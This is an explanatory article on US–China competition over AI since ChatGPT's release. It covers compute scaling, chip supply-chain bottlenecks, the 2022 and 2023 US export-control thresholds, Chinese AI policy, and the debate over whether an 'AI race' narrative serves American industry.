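# US–China competition over AI capabilities and chip supply since the release of ChatGPT

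## Why AI depends on a few chipmakers

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since late 2022 both governments have treated it as a source of national power. Much of their competition concerns hardware. The most capable AI models run on specialised chips that American companies design and a Taiwanese company manufactures, using machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. Washington restricts sales to China of the best of these chips and the machines that make them. Beijing has put state money into its own chip industry and has restricted exports of minerals that foreign chipmakers need.

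Wide public interest in AI dates from 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. It ran on a large language model, which is software that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT could draft a letter, explain a theorem or write a short computer program without having been programmed separately for each task. Researchers had been building language models for years, but few people outside the field knew that one general model could do so many kinds of work, or that developers had got this far largely by training bigger models. Any company or government that wanted a comparable model had to work out how much computing power it needed and who would sell it.

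### Training, inference and scaling

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Running a finished model is called inference, and it happens every time someone sends ChatGPT a question. Newer "reasoning" models need more inference than older ones because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. Training and inference both require processing power, usually called compute, which specialised chips supply.

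The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Training compute for the largest models has since grown about fivefold a year, and by early 2026 the compute for one run at the frontier (the small group of most capable models at a given time) cost around $500 million, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

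Developers pay these sums because training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better models, a pattern that the research group Epoch AI documents in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The returns diminish, however. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a cheaper way of training, expresses the relation in a formula:

C = K (1 − S)^(−1/α)

Here C is the compute spent on training and S is the model's average test score, from 0 to 1, so 1 − S is the share of answers it gets wrong. The number α governs how fast the compute needed for each further point grows, and K depends on the training recipe. If α is 0.5, halving the errors takes four times the compute. A developer who wants to go from 80% to 90% needs four times as much compute, and going from 90% to 95% takes four times as much again, for half as many points. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and the formula is an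 assumption that InfiX-V1's developers took from earlier scaling research and from economics. But it shows why companies that already own many chips keep ordering more.

Developers can also get around a shortage of chips by using better training methods, which lower K. A developer who cuts K to a quarter can reach 90% with the compute previously needed to reach 80%. One estimate from 2024 found that better methods cut K by a factor of two to six each year. However, a rival with many chips can usually learn the same methods.

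Compute does not guarantee a good model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared models before and after "post-training", the refinement that follows the initial heavy stage of training. Models built with more compute sometimes scored lower than models built with less before post-training, but the best score developers could reach after it rose steadily with compute. Compute seems to limit how well a model can score, and developers differ in how close they come to that limit.

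### From design to data centre

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is multiplying grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed for video games, does a great many at once. In 2017, the American company Nvidia added circuits for this purpose to its GPUs. Each circuit could multiply two four-by-four grids, which takes 64 multiplications and their additions, in one tick of the chip's clock (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). An AI chip is a processor built for this work. The best-known example is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000.

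Nvidia and its American competitor AMD design such chips for sale, and Google and Amazon design them for their own data centres. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and more than 66% of the computing capacity in use, partly because of its software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA, so a buyer who switches to another chip may have to rewrite a lot of code. Nvidia counts more than 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other tools. The designers also depend on software for laying out circuits. Its leading suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and the German-owned Siemens EDA, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the export rules from the Center for Strategic and International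 Studies.

Most of the designers own no chip factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For nearly all AI chips, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC uses light to print circuits onto discs of silicon, a process called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that use it. A standard EUV machine costs €170 million to €200 million and the newest type about €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which draws coarser lines. Between printings, other equipment lays down thin films, etches them and checks for flaws. The main suppliers of this equipment are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

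Manufacturers label each generation of chipmaking process in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably runs at only two or three plants, according to the treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The newest designs are moving to three nanometres. Most of TSMC's facilities are still in Taiwan, though it is also building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

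A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, and this problem has been getting worse. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at AI arithmetic doubled about every 1.4 years, while the speed of their memory took more than three years to double. The remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked and mounted beside the processor. It delivers about 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes a second for conventional memory, according to CSIS. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

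TSMC then joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step, called advanced packaging, held up production in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging lines, memory became the scarce part, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that a chip ships about 16 weeks after TSMC has made its processor, so buyers have to wait no matter how much they can spend.

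Contract manufacturers build the finished chips into servers. Nvidia's annual report lists Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, which manufactures mainly in Thailand, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The servers go to data centres, where cables link thousands of them to work on a single model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest networks of data centres for hire. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, use as much electricity as the population of Seattle and hold more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4.

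### Why some steps have one or two suppliers

Competition is much weaker at some of these steps than at others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure in competition law. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share, so four equal suppliers give 2,500 and a monopoly gives 10,000. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

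| Step | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud data centres | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The best-known AI companies, which sell models, face the most competition, while the bottlenecks lie among their suppliers' suppliers. This is partly because a plant for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts equal stress on know-how, because engineers have to tune the process until enough chips on each disc work for the plant to cover its costs, and outsiders find that skill very hard to copy. The barriers are even higher in lithography.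 According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the company buys from 5,100 suppliers, spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and needed almost ten years to bring its newest EUV machine to full specification. Some of its suppliers have no substitute either. All of its optics come from Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, according to an essay on longform.social about the annual report. A newcomer would have to reproduce this network while years behind a company that keeps improving its product.

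Such a bottleneck gives governments a point of control. When only one company sells a product, the government with authority over that company can cut off a buyer who could otherwise turn to suppliers in other countries. Akimitsu argues that losing supply is usually a greater danger to the buyer than a higher price. When an input makes up a tiny part of a product's cost, even a steep price rise hardly matters, but the product cannot be made without the input. The example is gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces about 99% of the world's supply, which gives Beijing control over access to it.

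American control has two weak points. ASML and TSMC are foreign companies, so Washington has to reach them through the American technology they use or through agreements with their governments. And a company that is the only supplier today may no longer be the only one in fifteen years. It also matters whether a government withholds chips or the machines that make them. AI chips stay useful for only a few years, but a country that obtains the machines can produce chips for many years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats this difference as a reason to worry more about factories than about chip sales.

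### The vocabulary of export controls

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS may judge licence applications case by case, or it may announce a presumption of denial, which means it will refuse a licence unless the exporter shows why the sale deserves an exception.

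Some controls apply to an item regardless of who in a given country buys it, while others apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS regards as a risk to American national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to ship them controlled items needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The best-known organisation on the list is the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) illustrates a weakness of such lists with Huawei's sale of its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor under its new owners, and Honor resumed buying American technology.

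The foreign direct product rule extends US export licence requirements to certain goods made outside the United States if the manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security widened the rule to cover chips made for Huawei. TSMC, like every advanced foundry, relies on American tools, so Huawei lost access to it.

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, BIS combined these instruments in a set of rules aimed at China's AI industry as a whole. The rules covered AI chips above certain performance thresholds, the software and machines for making such chips, and the components China would need to build those machines itself.

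### What China can make at home

The effect of an export control depends on whether the buyer can do without the restricted product. China can design AI chips, and Huawei's Ascend series made up roughly 6% of the AI chips shipped worldwide in 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Many Chinese companies still rely on American suppliers for chip design software. No Chinese company sells an EUV lithography machine. Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC supply some of the other chipmaking equipment, but Chinese factories still buy foreign tools where the rules allow it.

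China's leading foundry, SMIC, can make seven-nanometre chips, such as the processor in a phone that Huawei released in 2023. It prints the finest patterns in several passes on DUV machines, a slower method that TSMC once used. Memory was a harder problem. According to CSIS, Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E at the end of 2024, when leading AI chips already used a more advanced type. China is stronger in packaging and has about a quarter of the world market for packaging and testing, according to MacroPolo, but TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent build and run their own large data centres. Other countries rely on China to refine the minerals at the start of the supply chain far more than China relies on them.

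## How Washington and Beijing came to make AI a national priority

China's leaders made AI and chips a state priority several years before ChatGPT. In 2014 the government set up the first "Big Fund", a state investment fund for the chip industry. A year later it published Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy for replacing foreign suppliers in ten sectors, including information technology and robotics. Its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2018 Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leadership, that the country must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

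Officials at this stage were mostly thinking of specific uses of AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, which presents arguments from early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, lists facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. A much-advertised "AI megaproject" spent only $300 million, on dozens of small research projects. The 2017 plan still alarmed Americans. Transformer's May 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, reports that CSIS and the defence contractor Booz Allen compared the coming contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article.

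### How the 2022 controls came about

Donald Trump's first administration had already tried the legal tools on Huawei. The idea of using them against China's whole AI industry came largely from two groups of analysts. One was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Many of its other members came from the technology industry. In 2021 the commission warned that the United States was not ready for Chinese competition. It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China.

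The other group worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny ran it, and Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to restrict the flow of chips and chipmaking tools to China. By 2021 all four, and McGuire, had joined the Biden administration and were writing the policy they had proposed.

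Biden administration officials first planned export controls on chipmaking equipment, then extended the plan to AI chips. President Biden told them to keep the controls narrow but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China more generally, according to The Wire China's sources. He had approved the controls by early 2022. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it, even though talks with Japan and the Netherlands about joining the controls were going slowly. In August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. A former official said the exercises did not cause the controls but made them more urgent. That month the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

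American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as chips. On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said publicly that this was no longer enough: "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." The US export controls on chips followed on 7 October, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that month, Gregory Allen explained why the rules covered Chinese companies with no known military work. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to make the best commercial technology available to its armed forces. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its fastest processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but one of them, the National University of Defense Technology, got the processors anyway through shell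 companies. Biden's officials concluded that they could not keep AI chips from the Chinese military while allowing sales to anyone else in China.

Critics replied that the ban would help China in the long run by giving Chinese chip designers the customers they had struggled to win from Nvidia. Allen thought this would be true of a ban on chips alone, but the October rules also restricted the software and machines that Chinese companies would need to make a replacement. Nvidia and its allies in Washington have used a version of the critics' argument ever since.

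### General AI enters American policy

ChatGPT led many officials to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual tasks. According to Transformer, three ideas spread in Washington: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage over all others. If all three are true, even a short delay to Chinese progress could be decisive. In January 2025, reporters who had interviewed Biden's senior staff wrote that fear of losing to China in AI motivated all the staff's decisions on the technology.

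People in the AI industry made the same case. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" in which democratic allies would build powerful AI quickly, deny rivals the chips to do so, and offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits if they became democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the same year that "the free world's very survival is at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in its 2024 report.

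The Biden administration was divided over how strict the export controls should be. When officials revised them in 2023, the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one it was already selling there, but the White House and three other agencies refused. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," Raimondo said in December 2024. By then officials worried most about chips reaching China through other countries. In its last days, the administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which set conditions for selling AI chips almost anywhere in the world.

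### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose performance surprised many Americans. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But R1 could also support the case for tighter export controls. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia H800s, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with the 2022 export limits, and Washington didn't ban its sale to China until a year after those limits.

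Both parties in Congress now spoke of a race with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A few days later the Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule, which Sacks had said America had to scrap in order to win.

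Unlike Biden's advisers, Sacks thought America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, data centres and models. He preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to giving China an incentive to build its own. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said that expecting AGI to arrive soon had distracted people and done harm, and that the expectation had been "effectively proven wrong". If AGI is not close, there is less reason to make large sacrifices to delay China, and market share matters more. Phenomenal World (2025) also points to a commercial motive, arguing that American technology companies were looking abroad for growth because hardware controls had stopped being profitable for them.

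The administration set out this approach in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. In the foreword, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. The introduction, signed by Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, proposed making American chips, models and applications "the gold standard for AI worldwide". At home, the plan was to remove regulations, discourage states from passing their own AI laws, speed up the building of data centres and have the government, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI. It also called for American open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) that could rival China's.

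The plan kept Biden's controls and proposed new limits on the components of chipmaking machines. Kratsios said that month that the best chips should still not go to China. Weeks later, in August, the administration loosened the policy by allowing Nvidia and AMD to resume sales of some weaker AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The White House had also closed the National Security Council directorate that had shaped the controls, and BIS had lost at least 30% of its export-control staff, according to The Wire China.

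Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Action Plan, later told The Wire China that the military justification for the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He believed that the Chinese army would get the AI it wanted either way, and that the controls were about economic competition, which Biden's officials had always denied. The purpose matters because a government can bargain away an economic advantage more easily than something it has called essential to national security.

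Michael Horowitz, who worked on the diffusion rule at the Pentagon, explained that both approaches have a drawback. The more American chips there are abroad, the more likely some are to end up in China. But where Washington restricts sales, Chinese companies may eventually fill the gap.

### What Beijing decided

China's leaders first used the Chinese term for AGI in April 2023, when the Politburo called for its development. The term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". A few months later *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, defined it as AI that can do several kinds of task, unlike specialised systems, and described the technology as still in its early stages. When the industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI" projects, it envisaged data centres with 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building ones with 100,000.

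That same year Beijing wrote rules for generative AI. The search company Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot, ERNIE, in March 2023, but had to wait months for the internet regulator to finish the rules and grant a licence before it could open the chatbot to the public. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate takes this as a sign that Beijing was not in a race, since it held back its own companies to keep control of their models' output.

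DeepSeek's success brought the industry closer to the leadership. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi and Premier Li Qiang, and on 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the state media report, Xi said that to "win superiority" China had to "concentrate our efforts on mastering core technologies such as high-end microchips". He wanted development to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

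Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum* interpreted the session differently. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought it showed that China expected to compete through adoption rather than a race to AGI. Helen Toner of CSET noticed how little had changed since 2018: the report did not mention language models, AGI or superintelligence, and the invited lecturer was an expert on computer vision. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought Xi and the Politburo were competing for AI supremacy. In his view, they probably saw falling behind as an existential threat and suspected the United States of racing to AGI to gain a decisive advantage over China.

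The AI+ Initiative, a national programme to bring AI into science, industry, public services and government, followed in August 2025. It calls for "a thriving open-source ecosystem" but does not mention AGI. Jin and colleagues connect China's support for open models to American controls, since a model that anyone can run and modify leaves its users less dependent on foreign suppliers. They found that Chinese developers began copying open language-model projects to work on them much more often around major American policy announcements, while American developers hardly changed their behaviour. The timing fits their explanation but does not prove it, because Chinese policy had favoured open source before the controls.

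The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, gave AI much more attention than the 2021 plan. The term appears 52 times, up from six, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics noted in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). The planners promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. They also wanted a national network to share computing power between data centres, government purchases of computing services, and studies of very large AI clusters. They committed only to "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" on AGI, and the government's 2026 work report did not mention it. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, concluded that Beijing regards AGI as a worthwhile long-term research subject but does not want companies to pursue it at the expense of everything else.

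Chorzempa also found that the plan had a lot in common with Trump's. Both governments treated AI as crucial to strategic competition and wanted to speed up its development and use. They differed most over the role of the state. Washington wanted to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wanted to pay for and organise a supply chain independent of the United States.

### Is the race a story told by American companies?

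Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has argued that the story of a race between the two countries started out as a fiction and is still largely one. He made the argument in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2025 paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. There is no race unless both sides are trying to win, and only Americans seemed to be racing to AGI, mostly against each other. Many of those who warned about China also stood to gain from the warning. Transformer's investigation draws on a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, including Transformer's reporter and its editor, so the investigation and his argument do not independently confirm each other.

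There is strong evidence that American technology companies and investors have used competition with China as a lobbying argument. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. According to Lawfare, lobbyists used the same argument against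 state AI laws in general.

Military suppliers and investors also gained. Palantir and Scale AI, which had both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay on the free world's survival. By 2026 the fund reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, with large investments in energy, chips and data centres.

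Companies have commercial reasons both to oppose and to support export controls. Nvidia earned 21% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 13% in 2024, and it has lobbied hard against the controls, which it says "enriched Huawei". The equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired a well-known lobbyist and argued that the rules helped their foreign competitors. Anthropic sells access to models and has no chip sales to lose, so restrictions on Chinese developers weaken its competitors while costing it little. Amodei instead justifies the controls by arguing that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Fortune (2026) criticises him for emphasising safety at home while encouraging an arms race abroad. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded CSET while its staff were developing the case for controls. The foundation,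 now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.

Lobbying explains much of why politicians cite China when they oppose regulation. It explains the 2022 controls less well, because officials imposed them against the wishes of the chip and equipment companies that had the most to lose. A company can also profit from a claim about China that is true, so assessing the role of lobbying requires looking at what China is doing.

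*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke for The Wire China, bases its argument on official documents and on what Beijing has not done. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that the state had made no concerted effort to concentrate the country's computing power, as a serious attempt at AGI would probably require.

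Chinese spending was also far lower. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, spread across industries ranging from chips to robots and biomanufacturing. OpenAI and its partners intended to spend about $100 billion a year on their Stargate data centres alone. Alibaba promised to spend $52.4 billion on computing over three years, its largest investment ever, but Amazon's capital spending in 2024 was $77.8 billion.

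Low spending may have other causes, though. ChinaTalk's believer argues that Chinese companies would build larger clusters if American controls did not deny them the best chips. The sceptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but spread them across small data centres. The sceptic has the stronger argument for 2024, but China has since moved, in its Five-Year Plan, towards pooling computing power and studying very large clusters.

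Heads of Chinese AI companies have also said openly that they are pursuing AGI. "Our destination is AGI," DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called it the company's "ultimate goal". Like their American counterparts, they have an interest in impressing investors and recruits. Some of their rivals are more sceptical. Baidu's Robin Li, for example, said in the same period that the best AI was still far from AGI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. The report contrasts this with more mystical American ideas, but in practice the definition is close to the one most American companies use. The report also says that the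 state now owns part of DeepSeek, which makes it harder to separate the company's ambitions from the government's.

China's AI ambitions would worry American planners even if nobody in Beijing believed in AGI. Xi has spoken of winning "superiority" in AI since at least 2025, and the state put $47 billion into the third round of the Big Fund. According to the defence publisher Janes, the new Five-Year Plan is also meant to speed up the Chinese military's move to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous weapons.

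Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) dismisses the race on other grounds, arguing that AI methods spread so fast that a lead means little, and that the United States and its allies would never simply switch to Chinese suppliers. The second claim has not held up well. Jin and colleagues found that American developers took up new Chinese open models about as quickly as Chinese developers did, although American use levelled off sooner.

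Ó hÉigeartaigh is therefore right about a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Up to the spring of 2026, there was little evidence that China's government was racing to AGI, and American companies had exaggerated that danger for their own benefit. There was a lot of evidence that the government wanted to lead in AI and stop depending on American chips. The exaggerated danger may also become real if, as Triolo suspects, Chinese leaders believe the United States is racing and respond.

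### The elections of November 2026

The industry also expected the argument about China to persuade voters. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign group that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two groups of its own. Trump has used similar language, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

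By the autumn of 2026 many Americans had other worries about AI. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

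In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that AI had probably decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly, which made strong AI legislation much more likely. Any such law would still need Trump's signature.

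## How US rules decide which chips China may buy

US export controls on chips rely mostly on numerical thresholds. An exporter compares a chip's speed and a few other figures from its data sheet with the thresholds for AI chips, which are listed under 3A090 in the Commerce Control List, the US government's catalogue of dual-use goods. The comparison shows whether the exporter can sell the chip to China freely, must first give the government a chance to object, or needs a licence that BIS will almost certainly refuse.

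BIS reviews most licence applications for chips above the main thresholds with a presumption of denial, so Gregory Allen of CSIS described the 2022 controls as a legal licence requirement that was a ban in practice. The controls applied equally to the Chinese army, a Chinese internet company and an American company running a data centre in China.

### The 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule of 7 October, restricted a chip only if it met two conditions at once:

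- Its speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used, was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. AI chips can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels the difference. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits.

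The second condition concerned the interconnect, the links between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly pass results to one another, so slow links leave fast processors idle. Allen explained that the condition was meant to limit the controls to chips for data centres and supercomputers. China could still buy powerful processors for machines that work alone, such as game consoles.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions, but Nvidia only had to get below one of them to keep selling. It slowed the interconnect, left the processors almost unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service gives the reduced interconnect speed as 400 gigabytes a second, while CSIS gives 300 for the H800. Both figures are under the limit. The H800 was much slower than the H100 at the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations, but just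 as fast at AI arithmetic. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and made up for the slower links by changing how it divided the work among the chips.

CSIS also criticizes the interconnect limit as easy to evade because a manufacturer could understate a chip's speed or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could raise later. However, the rule covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed, so the adjustable chip would have violated it. The A800 and H800 were legal, but by 2023 BIS had concluded that some chips outside the controls were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had restricted.

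### The 2023 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, dropped the interconnect condition. It gave the speed measure a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Data sheets already count both, so an exporter can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

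BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split a restricted chip into several smaller ones, each below the TPP limit, and a buyer could combine them in a data centre. Splitting a chip doesn't lower its performance density, because a quarter of the chip has a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area.

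The two numbers together determine what happens to a data-centre chip bound for China:

| TPP | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | free | free | free | free |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | free | free | notify | licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | free | notify | notify | licence |
| 4,800 or more | licence | licence | licence | licence |

"Notify" means the seller must tell BIS before the first shipment and wait 25 days while government agencies decide whether to object. "Licence" means the seller must apply for a licence, and the application faces a presumption of denial.

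Chips not designed or marketed for data centres face looser rules. Those with a TPP below 4,800 are unrestricted, and those above it need only the notification. BIS made this exception so that the limits would not catch more and more consumer products as those products got faster.

The destination and the buyer matter too. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, to stop chips reaching China through them. BIS presumes approval for most of these countries, but it presumes denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS wanted to stop Chinese cloud companies from setting up data centres abroad with chips they could not import. A Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited such rentals, according to the Congressional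 Research Service, but the Trump administration withdrew it.

### The H100 and the H20

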